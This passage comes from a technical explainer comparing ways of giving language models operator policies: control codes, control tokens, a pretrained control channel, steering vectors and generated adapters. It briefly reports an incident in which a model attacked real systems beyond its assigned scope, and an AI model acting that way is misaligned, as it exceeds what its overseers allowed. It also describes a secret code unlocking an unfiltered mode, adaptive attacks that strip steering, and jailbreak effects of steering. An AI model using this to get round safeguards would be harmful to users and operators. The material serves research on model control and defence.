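The switch also didn't always work. With the constructive code, 95.8% of responses were constructive. With the refusal code, the model refused 88.6% of the time, and nearly all its other responses were constructive. With the unfiltered code, 67.8% of responses were unsafe. Some of the safe responses with that code were not failures, since one of the five test sets includes innocent questions, and most of the safe responses on that set were answers to those. Anyone who needed a guaranteed refusal would still have to get it from other software.

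The researchers extended the method to two sets of rules by adding a readable code for American norms and another for Chinese ones. A single model trained on both scored an average of 97.5 in English and 95.1 in Chinese, about the same as the separate models. Its English average fell to 90.8 with a wrong string in place of the right code, and to 94.0 with no system prompt. A wrong or missing code therefore seems to make the model somewhat less safe without switching it to the unfiltered behaviour.

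The codes reach the model in the same stream as the rest of its input, even though they look like passwords. The server adds the code to the system prompt and hides it from users, so the main protection is secrecy, and system prompts sometimes leak. Si and colleagues compare the code's security to that of any other secret in a system prompt. Their tests with random strings show how the model responds to a wrong guess, but not how it responds when a customer has learned the right code and types it into a message.

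Because of the unfiltered behaviour, the researchers did not release the original model. They published a version that replaced this behaviour with one for general assistance. The choice of code still greatly affected safety in this version. The general assistance behaviour made the model more helpful, but its rate of safe responses across six test sets was 62%, compared with 97% for the constructive behaviour. The release also raises the question of how auditors could tell that a model has no hidden unfiltered mode.

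The same team soon found three behaviours too coarse. In *Beyond Static Alignment*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that a medical chatbot should discuss how morphine works but refuse to explain how to make weapons. A single code for the whole deployment cannot do both. Their newer system, PACT, trains a fixed set of rules for the gravest risks into the model. For everything else, the operator describes categories of risk in the prompt and assigns each an action: comply, redirect or refuse. The model names the request's category, then takes the assigned action. PACT keeps some structure because the actions come from a fixed list, but the categories are again written in ordinary language.

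### A few vectors for each rule

Another way to get finer control is to give every rule its own code. Retraining a model for each rule would be expensive, so Peng and colleagues train only the control tokens. They want to let an operator combine rules as needed, for instance when something is suitable for adults but not for children, or legal in one country but not in another.

Five vectors for a rule contain about 20,500 trainable numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, the larger of the two models tested, which represents each token with 4,096 numbers. The LoRA adapter used for comparison had 33.6 million trainable numbers.

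Rules are hard to combine. When the researchers trained each rule's vectors separately, correct refusals fell to around 50% with two active rules and 33% with three, roughly what we would expect if one rule's vectors overrode the others. The vectors therefore have to be trained in combination, but *K* rules have 2*ᴷ* − 1 possible combinations. Five rules have 31, and twenty have more than a million.

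Peng and colleagues keep this manageable by fixing the amount of training data for each size of combination. Let *Nᵣ* be the number of examples for combinations of *r* rules. Every such combination then gets an equal share:

examples per combination = *Nᵣ* ÷ (number of combinations of *r* rules)

If each combination size gets 500 examples that call for a refusal, five single rules get 100 each, and the ten possible pairs get 50 each. The total grows with the number of sizes instead of the number of combinations, but each large combination gets little training when there are many rules.

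The training treats forbidden and permitted requests differently. When a request falls under an active rule, the target is a fixed refusal, and the loss is the usual one for predicting its tokens. When it doesn't, the vectors should leave the model's behaviour alone. The researchers therefore run the frozen model on the request without the vectors, run it again with them, and penalise the difference:

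*L* = *L*(predicting the response) + *λ* × KL(*p*(without vectors) ‖ *p*(with vectors))

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. Because the comparison covers every possible next token, it gives the vectors much more detailed guidance than a label marking a refusal as wrong. The weight of the comparison is set by *λ*, which was 1 in the main experiments. Training one model to match another's probabilities is called distillation, though here both are the same model, with and without the vectors.

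The researchers collected 500 requests about each of five topics: addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex. They checked that mainstream models would normally answer these requests. They then added 500 unrelated requests and kept 600 of the 3,000 for the final test. GPT-5 judged whether each response was a refusal. The next table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B with five vectors per rule. "Needless" means the share of permitted requests that the model refused.

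| Active rules | Text: correct refusals | Text: needless | LoRA: correct refusals | LoRA: needless | Control tokens: correct refusals | Control tokens: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | 10.2% | 99.4% | 7.3% | 99.8% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 13.6% | 99.5% | 6.6% | 99.8% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 51.7% | 11.2% | 98.3% | 6.3% | 100.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 44.5% | 13.9% | 98.9% | 6.1% | 100.0% | 1.8% |

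With four text rules, the model answered more than half of the requests it should have refused, and it refused about one in seven permitted requests. Adding three text rules lowered its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 0.552 to 0.527. With control tokens, the score was 0.551.

Most of the gap between 44.5% and 100% reflects the difference between a trained model and an untrained one. The control tokens were trained on 1,800 examples from the same collection as the test. The text baseline used no training examples. It was a summary of each forbidden topic that GPT-5 wrote for the system prompt, and the researchers do not report trying to improve it. The LoRA adapter was trained, and it came within two points of the control tokens on correct refusals. But it refused more permitted requests than the control tokens did, and the control tokens are also far smaller and easier to combine.

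The task also suits control tokens. A request about betting is fairly easy to recognise, and the correct response is always the same refusal. The shop's agent, by contrast, would have to compare an amount with $200, check for approval and sometimes pay. The experiment doesn't show that five vectors could encode such a rule. Both models were also small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and a leading 2026 model would probably follow four short text rules much better than they did.

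Adding a rule takes a little more training. Peng and colleagues started with vectors for two topics and trained vectors for a third without retraining the existing ones. Correct refusals fell from 99.8% to 99.4%. The shop could add its ban on gift card refunds the same way if it had a few hundred examples, whereas a manager using a system prompt would only need to write one sentence.

### Text and vectors on more equal terms

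*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that is more favourable to text prompts, because it uses 15 instructions that ordinary models already follow fairly well, such as answering in Spanish, using 50 to 70 words, or writing in capitals. A program can check most of these directly, so the results depend less on another model's judgement.

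The researchers trained one vector for each instruction and kept the model frozen. For each training prompt, they ran the model once with the written instruction and once with the vector in its place, then adjusted the vector to reduce the divergence between the two sets of probabilities. They wrote every instruction in ten ways so that the vector would not depend on one wording. The training target was thus the model's output when given the text instruction, whereas Peng and colleagues had used a fixed refusal.

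They then trained one more vector to mean "and", placed between the vectors for two instructions. The instruction vectors stayed fixed while the "and" vector learned from many different pairs. An extra term in the loss kept it from resembling any single instruction. The table gives the share of responses from Qwen3-8B that met all the requirements. A "new" combination includes at least one instruction that had its own vector but was not used to train the "and" vector.

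| Instructions | Text only | Vectors only | Text and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairs | 90.7% | 90.9% | 92.2% |
| New pairs | 71.8% | 76.9% | 76.3% |
| Three, all familiar | 83.7% | 83.1% | 87.9% |
| Three, some new | 54.0% | 59.5% | 62.9% |

Text and vectors performed almost equally on familiar pairs. Text did not collapse as it had in the refusal experiment, which suggests that much of the earlier gap came from a weak text baseline and a task that the model had not practised. The vectors did better on new combinations by about five points, but this advantage depended on the learned "and". When the researchers placed the vectors side by side without it, success on new pairs fell to 62.1%, well below text.

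Text does have one advantage that might matter to an operator with several rules. With three instructions, its success depended less on their order than the vectors' success did. An operator would not expect the order of two unrelated rules to matter, and might not think to test it. In a further experiment with four instructions, the vectors alone became unstable, while text and vectors together held up better.

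The advantage over text also varied between models. On Qwen3-14B, the largest model in the study, the vectors succeeded on 68.0% of new combinations of three and text on 61.4%. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, text was slightly ahead, at 40.2% to 39.5%, but using both raised success to 52.9%. Radevski and colleagues tested only matters of form, such as length and language, so the gain might not carry over to rules about refunds. Still, an operator who trains a control token can keep the sentence it came from, and using both gave the best results on most of the models tested.

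## The case for a separate control channel built in during pretraining

Control codes and control tokens share a sequence with the customer's message, so later text can still weaken their effect. Castillo and colleagues instead give the model the policy through a separate channel and train it to use that channel from the start of pretraining. They object that developers usually train for control only in the last 1% or so of the training tokens, after the model has already learned to follow its context. Their main model, MANCELLE-3B, has 3 billion parameters.

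### Guessing the source from the context

The argument for a separate channel starts from how an ordinary model predicts text. Suppose all its training data came from Wikipedia and Reddit. Nobody tells the model which of the two it is continuing, so its prediction is an average over both:

*p*(next | context) = *p*(next | context, Wikipedia) × *p*(Wikipedia | context) + *p*(next | context, Reddit) × *p*(Reddit | context)

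Suppose the next word is an insult 0.1% of the time on Wikipedia and 5% of the time on Reddit. The text so far reads like an encyclopedia, so the model gives Wikipedia a probability of 95% and Reddit 5%. The chance of an insult is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.35%.

Now somebody adds three chatty sentences, each five times as likely to appear on Reddit as on Wikipedia. The odds on Wikipedia drop from 19:1 to 19:125, a probability of about 13%. The chance of an insult rises to about 4.4%, more than twelve times what it was, although nobody asked for one.

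Whoever writes the context therefore controls the model's guess about the source. If the operator supplies the source directly, the guess drops out of the formula and the chance of an insult is 0.1%, however chatty the text. The chance stays at 0.1% only because the example assumes a constant insult rate for each site. In reality, the context also affects the remaining term, *p*(next | context, Wikipedia), so text can still influence the model when the operator supplies the source. For example, an encyclopedia article quoting an angry letter may well continue with an insult.

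Real models do respond to a stated source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of training. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 60.9% on a common-sense test when the prompt began with a trivia site's address, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address also made the model's output much less toxic. But the addresses were ordinary text, so a customer could type one too.

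Context can also weaken an instruction's effect even when nobody is trying to subvert it. Anthropic investigated a security exercise in which its model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems after a configuration error left it connected to the internet. The investigators replayed parts of the session with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when three more turns followed it. A control channel can supply the same signal at every step, so later turns don't separate the model from the signal.

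### Inside MANCELLE-3B

MANCELLE-3B replaces the single choice between Wikipedia and Reddit with 844 features. Each can be +1 (the coming text has this feature), −1 (it doesn't) or 0 (unspecified). To choose the features, Castillo and colleagues started from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's hidden states down into many features, few of them active at any one token. Theirs finds 65,536 features in Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model. Picking the features by hand would have meant guessing what operators might later want to control, and a wrong guess would have meant pretraining the model again.

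Many of these features were rare, redundant or impossible to interpret. The researchers removed the rarest and most common ones and used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to filter out the unclear ones, which left 16,261. They checked 150 of the model's decisions and agreed with about 80%. They then grouped features with similar descriptions and kept the 844 groups that best covered the training text.

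To label that text, software split it into segments of roughly 256 tokens and ran each one through Gemma separately. For each segment, it marked 1 to 48 of the most active features as +1 and up to 48 inactive features as −1. These counts varied at random so that the model would not learn to rely on a particular number.

These labels describe the very text that the model is learning to predict, so they leak part of the answer. The leak is deliberate. Let *C* be the context, *Y* the next segment and *F* its features. The entropy *H*(*Y* | *C*) measures how uncertain *Y* remains for someone who knows *C*, and a model that ignores the features cannot get its average loss for the segment below this. A model that uses them can get down to *H*(*Y* | *C*, *F*). The difference is the mutual information:

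*I*(*Y*; *F* | *C*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*, *F*)

The larger this number, the more training rewards the model for using the channel.

A model trained on ordinary documents would gain little from the channel, since the first half of a recipe already reveals that the second half will be about cooking. The researchers therefore spliced documents together, switching to the continuation of another document at 15% of the boundaries between segments. A recipe might turn into an explanation of tax law, with the tax features marked +1 and the missing cooking features marked −1. At these points the context is misleading, and only the channel correctly indicates what comes next. In a test with smaller models, splicing made steering at full strength 12.2% more effective, with no loss of fluency.

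The features enter through an encoder with 27 layers, as many as the decoder, which writes the text. Each decoder layer has an extra step called cross-attention, in which the text's hidden states take in a weighted sum of the encoder's vectors for the current segment. Nothing passes from the decoder back to the encoder, so once software has chosen the features, no wording in a customer's message can change the vectors that represent them.

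Choosing the features at run time is harder, because there is no finished text to extract them from. MANCELLE-3B fills the gap by predicting its own. An extra output estimates which features the next segment will have, and the training loss includes the error in that estimate:

*L* = *L*(next token) + 0.1 × *L*(next features)

After each segment, software sets the features with the highest estimates to +1 and those with the lowest to −1. The model can then write without guidance, but the features are again guessed from context, so an operator who wants control has to override them. A strength setting blends the operator's features with the predicted ones. At 0, only the predicted features are used, and at 6, the operator's features stay fixed for the whole reply.

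### Turning a sentence into features

An operator who wants replies that involve mortgages has to know which of the 844 features to set. One method uses 144 example texts, half of which express the concept. Software averages each feature's activity within each half and subtracts one average from the other, giving a vector with one number per feature.

Since collecting examples for every rule would be tedious, the researchers also built a version that needs only a one-sentence description. An embedding model turns the sentence into a vector *e* of 768 numbers and does the same with the description of every feature. Software then compares *e* with each feature's vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Rescaling the similarities produces a list *r* with a number between −1 and 1 for each feature.

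The list was a poor match for the vectors computed from examples, with a similarity of just 0.03. A feature's description is only a rough guide to how the model's output changes when someone switches the feature on. The researchers therefore added a learned correction:

features = tanh(*r* + *U* σ(*V* *e*))

The matrix *V* compresses the sentence's 768 numbers to 32, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, *U* expands the result to 844 numbers, and tanh keeps each one between −1 and 1. The researchers fitted *U* and *V* once, using concepts that did not appear in the tests. On new concepts, the similarity rose from 0.03 to 0.41.

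Steering improved much less. On a 0-to-2 scale of how strongly replies expressed the requested concept, the uncorrected list scored 1.10 and the corrected one 1.14, while vectors computed from examples scored 1.31. The correction also made the replies somewhat better written and more relevant. Similarity to the example-based vector seems to be a weak guide to whether a set of features will steer well.

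The sentence method has a worse problem with prohibitions, which make up many of an operator's rules. When the researchers described what the model should avoid, the method steered the model towards it, because it captured the topic but missed the negation. Reversing the signs of a concept's features worked far better. An operator who wants no talk of loans would therefore need to describe loans and flip the signs, which is simple but error-prone.

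### Steering when nobody attacks

The researchers measured steering with AxBench, a benchmark that pairs concepts with unrelated questions. A language model scores each reply from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, relevance to the question and fluency. In one test, the question was why Kobe beef is so expensive, and the concept was loans and mortgages. At steering strength 1, MANCELLE-3B wrote about marbling and cattle breeding. At strength 6, it compared the beef to a blue-chip stock with a favourable credit risk.

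Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, the two stronger models in the comparison, were trained on at least 20 times as much text as MANCELLE-3B. Pythia-2.8B is a closer match in size and training. Two fairer baselines are versions of Pythia trained on the same 361,000 steered conversations used to finish training MANCELLE-3B. One version received the concept as a written instruction and the other as a SteerLM-style list of features and levels. The table shows results for 100 concepts, at the setting that gave each method its highest concept score.

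| Model and policy input | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, features from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| MANCELLE-3B, features from a sentence | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, text | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| SmolLM3-3B, text | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |
| Pythia, text | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia trained on steered data, text | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Pythia trained on steered data, list | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |

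Without an attacker, the channel has no clear advantage over text. The two stronger models followed a written instruction about as well and wrote far more fluently, and the trained Pythia expressed the concept more strongly than anything else in the table. These scores are also rather noisy. Three people rated 150 of the replies, and their concept scores matched the judge's 60% of the time but one another's only 54%.

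### Steering under attack

The three attacks are adaptive and are meant to remove the steered concept from the reply while leaving the reply usable. In the first, a language model searches for effective attack text. In the second, a model is trained with reinforcement learning to write it. The third uses optimised vectors, called soft prompts, instead of words and requires access to the target model's weights.

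For the learned attacker, the researchers counted only concepts that a method had steered successfully before the attack. They called a concept broken if its score fell by at least half a point while fluency fell by no more than that. The other two columns show how much of the original concept score remained.

| Model and policy input | Kept after search | Broken by learned attacker | Kept after soft prompts |
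|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, features from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| MANCELLE-3B, features from a sentence | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, text | 26% | 37 of 39 | 45% |
| SmolLM3-3B, text | 19% | 36 of 38 | 34% |
| Pythia trained on steered data, text | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33% |
| Pythia trained on steered data, list | 73% | 11 of 33 | 36% |

The trained Pythia kept 85% with text alone, so the gap between 92% and 26% is weaker evidence for the channel than it appears. After the search attack, Pythia's concept score was still higher than MANCELLE-3B's, at 1.41 to 1.23. Much of the fragility of text in the first column may therefore come from using models that had never been trained in this kind of steering.

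The channel's advantage is clearer against the stronger attackers. The learned attacker brought the trained Pythia's average score down to 1.14, while MANCELLE-3B, with features from examples, stayed at 1.33. With soft prompts, the trained Pythia scored 0.56 and MANCELLE-3B scored 1.06. When the researchers restricted the soft prompts to mixtures of real tokens, which is closer to what a customer could type, MANCELLE-3B kept 91% of its score and the trained Pythia kept 33%.

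The comparison puts text at a disadvantage in one respect. The steering instruction went into the user's message, just before the question, and the attack text came later in the same message, so the two had equal authority. Under the rule OpenAI's researchers wrote for their checking model, the later of two equal instructions wins, so a model that dropped the concept was arguably doing the right thing. An operator would put the policy in the system message of a model trained to rank system messages above user messages. Comparing the channel with that setup would be a stronger test than comparing it with any of the text baselines here.

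MANCELLE-3B and Pythia also differ in their pretraining data and architecture. To isolate the effect of the channel, the researchers trained MANCELLE-400M, with 412 million parameters, and an ordinary model with 399 million on the same data. Without an attack, MANCELLE-400M scored 1.51 for the concept. The ordinary model scored 0.76 with text and 0.93 with a LoRA adapter trained for each concept. A steering vector raised its score to 1.43 but made its replies incoherent.

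After the attacks, MANCELLE-400M still scored between 1.25 and 1.50 with features from examples, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83. This is good evidence that the channel makes a small model easier to steer. It is weaker evidence that the channel makes steering more robust to attacks, because steering had little effect on the ordinary model to begin with, and a similar share of that effect remained after the attacks. The researchers also didn't give the ordinary model the text training that had worked so well on Pythia.

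### What the channel costs

MANCELLE-3B is weaker than its rivals. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 35.0%, compared with 38.6% for Pythia and 57.0% for Qwen2.5-3B. It solved 14% of a set of programming problems, while Qwen2.5-3B solved 69%. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to repeated training data, since their model went through the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times.

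The smaller models were trained on the same data, so repetition does not explain their results. On a combined scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect, MANCELLE-400M scored 0.154 and the ordinary model 0.221. Splicing made little difference to such scores, so the channel itself may use up capacity that a small model needs for other things. It is unknown whether the channel would have the same effect on a large model.

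Labelling also takes a lot of computation. It used only 5–10% of the computing budget for MANCELLE-3B because the researchers labelled a small dataset and reused it. For a dataset without repeats, they estimate that labelling would take about half as much computation as pretraining, which would be very expensive for a company training a leading model.

The protection also depends on what the attacker can access. MANCELLE-3B feeds additional vectors for each token directly into 14 of its layers. When an attack could choose these vectors freely, only 28% of the steering survived. In another test, subtracting the concept from the hidden states removed up to 39% of MANCELLE-3B's concept score before fluency suffered badly, compared with 11% for text steering on Qwen2.5-3B. Anyone who downloads the weights can carry out both attacks, but a customer in a chat window can't.

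Another weakness is that the model predicts its own features from the text. At partial strength those predictions still have an effect, so an attacker might be able to change them with a suitable message. Castillo and colleagues consider this possible but expect it to require access to the model's internals. Their main tests ran at strength 6, where the predictions have no effect. Lowering the strength also weakens the steering. At strength 3 the concept score was only 0.37, compared with 0.27 for an unsteered model.

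For the refund agent, the greatest limitation is that the tested features describe topics and style. The tests steer single replies of up to 128 tokens, with no tools and no long sessions like the one Anthropic investigated. A refund feature might change how often the agent talks about refunds, but an attacker could try to redirect a refund to another card without changing the subject. The experiments also do not show that switching a topic off would stop the model from calling a payment tool.

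Other developers have also built controls into pretraining. In Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, more than 84% of the contribution to each predicted token comes from a set of concepts that an operator can edit at run time. The method in AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) is closer to a system of permissions. It confines dangerous knowledge to separate modules, which software can switch on for trusted users. The researchers tested it on models with up to 5 billion parameters. The modules control only what the model knows, so the shop would still need another way to limit its refunds.

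## The case for turning the policy into activations or weights

Few operators can pretrain a model with its own control channel. Steering vectors and adapters work on a model that someone else has trained, and neither takes up space in the context window. But both require access to the model's internals, so an operator needs either an open-weight model or the developer's cooperation.

### Building a steering vector

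Suppose the shop wants its agent to be more cautious about refunds. An engineer writes pairs of examples that differ only in whether the reply is cautious, runs the model on each one and records the hidden state at a chosen layer. The simplest steering vector is the average difference over all *N* pairs:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*h*(cautious) − *h*(incautious)]

At run time, software adds *αv* to each hidden state at that layer. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic:

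| | Cautious | Incautious | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Second pair | (5, 3) | (1, 0) | (4, 3) |
| Average | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

The steering vector is (3, 1). If a customer's message produces the hidden state (2, 0) and *α* is 0.5, the steered state is (2, 0) + 0.5 × (3, 1) = (3.5, 0.5), which the remaining layers then process.

Caution lowered the second number in the first pair and raised it in the second pair, but the vector raises it for every customer.

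Engineers can also train a vector by starting with random numbers and adjusting them until the steered model assigns high probability to example replies that show the desired behaviour. This takes more computation than averaging but usually steers better.

### Steering against prompting

Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench in 2025 to compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning. The overall score for a reply combines its three marks, for concept, relevance and fluency, in a harmonic mean:

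score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The harmonic mean gives a reply a low overall score if any one of its marks is low. A reply with 2 for concept, 2 for relevance and 0.5 for fluency scores 1.0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.5. A vector that forces loans into every sentence therefore gains little if it makes the sentences incoherent.

Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, list AxBench's results for 500 concepts on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2:

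| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT, a small trained edit to hidden states | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA adapter | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Mean-difference steering vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Feature from a sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |

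Text scored highest on both models, and its lead was much greater on the larger one. The mean-difference vector scored less than a third as much as a plain instruction.

Later methods closed most of the gap. Better selection of sparse autoencoder features raised their score on the larger model to 0.546. RePS trained vectors on pairs of replies, one that used the concept and one that didn't. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the strength *α* together with the direction, so nobody had to search for a good strength for each vector. They also added the vector only to a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt, not to the generated reply.

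| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| RePS vector on every token | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Vector on a few prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

Vectors now lead on two of the three models, though on the largest the margin is small and the test covered only 100 concepts. (The text score for the smallest model differs from the one in the previous table because AxBench uses a different set of concepts for each layer.)

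Steering can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with the concept. Bao and colleagues gave the steered models a short test of school-level arithmetic problems and measured the percentage they solved:

| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Text prompt | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Vector on every token | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
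| Vector on a few prompt tokens | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 |

The losses in the third row would be unacceptable in a refund agent that has to add up two $150 payments, and even those in the last row would be a serious problem. The arithmetic prompts, at around 1,000 tokens, were also longer than AxBench's. With these longer prompts, text steered better than vectors on all three models. On Qwen2.5, text scored 1.47, compared with 1.08 for the vector applied to a few tokens. An agent's prompt is usually longer still, so the AxBench scores probably overstate how well vectors would work as a policy input for agents.

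### Converting a prompt into a vector

AxBench measures how well a method inserts a topic. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model responds safely to harmful requests, including 48 kinds of jailbreak, which is closer to testing a policy. They built vectors from safe and unsafe answers in two ways. One was a plain mean difference, and the other used a sparse autoencoder to keep only the features that were clearly more active, and more often active, in safe answers.

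On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, the average rate of safe responses was 83.9% without steering, 88.6% with the better of two safety prompts, 95.1% with the mean-difference vector and 97.6% with the filtered one. The filtered vector reduced accuracy on arithmetic problems from 75.7% to 71.7%, a far smaller loss than Bao and colleagues found. This may be because steering towards safe answers interferes less with arithmetic than steering towards an unrelated topic.

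That comparison favours vectors, since they came from example answers that the prompts did not contain. The researchers therefore converted the prompts themselves into vectors:

1. They ran the model with the safety prompt followed by a space, and recorded the hidden state at the space.
2. They ran it with the space alone and recorded the hidden state again.
3. They subtracted the second state from the first.

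Wang and colleagues then replaced the written prompt with the vector. Both the plain and filtered vectors resisted the jailbreaks significantly better than the prompts they came from. The researchers also measured the model's attention to the harmful part of each request. Earlier research had found that jailbreaks work partly by reducing this attention, and the vectors kept it higher and steadier than the prompts did. Their explanation is that a prompt's influence can fade as it passes through the layers, while a vector acts directly on the layer it is added to.

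This is the best evidence that the same policy can be more robust as a vector than as text. But the policy was a general reminder to be responsible and avoid harmful content, which a vector can express quite well just by making the model more likely to refuse. A rule with a specific number, such as the $200 limit, would be a much harder test.

A vector also has an adjustable strength, which a sentence lacks. Adding up to 16 good or bad examples to the prompt moved the rate of safe responses between 58.8% and 83.4%, while changing the vector's strength moved it between 16.6% and 100%. The top of that range is misleading because the model's fluency dropped sharply at high strengths, and an incoherent reply can count as safe.

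### Where steering vectors fail

An operator needs a policy to work with each customer, and an average can hide many failures. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested mean-difference vectors on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's attitudes and behaviour. For each question, they measured how far the vector moved the model towards the answer that matched the intended behaviour. The average effect was positive, but the vectors moved the model away from that answer on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

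The disagreement between the pairs in the arithmetic example helps explain this. The vector worked well and rarely backfired when the differences between paired hidden states pointed in similar directions, but when they were scattered, their average represented few of the individual cases. An engineer could measure this agreement before using a vector and reject behaviours without a consistent direction. Braun and colleagues tested only Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

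Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, found similar unevenness in two newer models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They built 36 vectors for writing styles and tuned the layer and strength of each. Bullet points, a formal tone and capital letters for emphasis were among the easiest styles to produce, while rhyme, screenplay format and if-then sentences were among the hardest. The easy styles tend to affect a whole reply and resemble how the model often writes anyway, whereas rhyme matters only at the ends of lines. A refund limit is more like rhyme, because it should have no effect until a particular point in the conversation.

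The vectors, extracted from answers to short questions such as how to improve at public speaking, were also less reliable on other tasks. Many styles weakened when the vectors were applied to emails and especially summaries, although the tweet style became stronger.

Combining vectors caused further losses. The researchers tried five ways of applying two at once, including averaging them and adding them at different layers. Every method reduced the average strength of the two styles by at least 15 points out of 100. For Qwen, the best method reduced it by 20 points, and three of the five made the text largely incoherent. With four vectors, most methods no longer produced the requested styles. The shop has three rules, so these losses affect it more directly than any single vector's score.

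Steering can also change behaviour that the operator didn't mean to change. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) applied vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness to six models with up to 32 billion parameters, then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. Nobody had tampered with the vectors to make them dangerous. For harmful requests without a jailbreak, compliance usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreaks, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait.

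To explain this, the researchers calculated a refusal direction, the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Jailbreaks succeeded more often with vectors that pointed against this direction and less often with vectors that pointed along it. For one type of jailbreak, alignment with the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in every model except the smallest. However, one vector that protected against jailbreaks also made a model refuse far more innocent requests.

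One remedy is to remove the overlap. In the two-number example, suppose that refusal corresponds to a fall in the second number. Adding (3, 1) raises that number and so makes refusals rarer, while adding (3, 0) leaves it unchanged. Li and colleagues removed the overlap from real vectors, but this reduced the unwanted effect by only about 15–25% in the five larger models. Refusal may involve several directions, or later layers may recreate the removed part. A shop that steered its agent towards friendliness would therefore have to retest the agent's refusals even after correcting the vector.

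### Generating a vector from a description

A hypernetwork saves the operator from building a separate vector for every rule. After training on many descriptions, it can handle a new one in three steps:

1. The hypernetwork encodes the written description as hidden states.
2. Its final layers turn those states into a steering vector or the matrices of a LoRA adapter.
3. Software adds the vector or adapter to the main model and runs it on the customer's message, without the description in the prompt.

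Sun and colleagues built HyperSteer, which uses a hypernetwork to output steering vectors. The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the main model with the later layers removed. The researchers trained it on about 16,000 steering prompts from AxBench, such as an instruction to answer in C++ syntax, with 72 user prompts for each. They kept the main model frozen and adjusted the hypernetwork until its vectors made the main model likely to produce the example replies.

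The comparison covered three versions. The first received only the steering prompt, the second also received the user's message, and the third used cross-attention to read the main model's hidden states for that message. The "unseen" prompts were 500 steering prompts that were absent from training.

| Policy input | 2 billion, seen | 2 billion, unseen | 9 billion, seen | 9 billion, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
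| Text prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, steering prompt only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, with the user's message | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, with hidden states | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

The best version slightly beat text on steering prompts it had been trained on but scored 14–20% lower than text on new ones. It still beat the trained vectors in the original AxBench comparison on new prompts, even though each of those vectors had its own training examples. More data should help, but slowly, because each tenfold increase in the number of training prompts added a roughly constant amount to the score.

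The best version has a drawback for an operator who wants to keep customers from influencing the policy, because its vector depends on the main model's hidden states, which depend on the customer's message. MANCELLE-3B's encoder, by contrast, takes no input from the text. The operator could choose the version that uses only the steering prompt, but on new prompts it scored just over half as much as text with the larger model and less than half with the smaller.

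### Generating an adapter from a document

An adapter changes many weight matrices and can hold more information than a single vector, but it is harder to generate. Text-to-LoRA (Charakorn et al., 2025) generates an adapter by running one small network many times. Each time, the network receives a representation of the task and the layer and matrix to change, and outputs the weights for that part. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *SHINE* that this generates each part in isolation, although a model's layers have to work together.

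Their system, also called SHINE, turns a document into an adapter for Qwen3-8B as follows:

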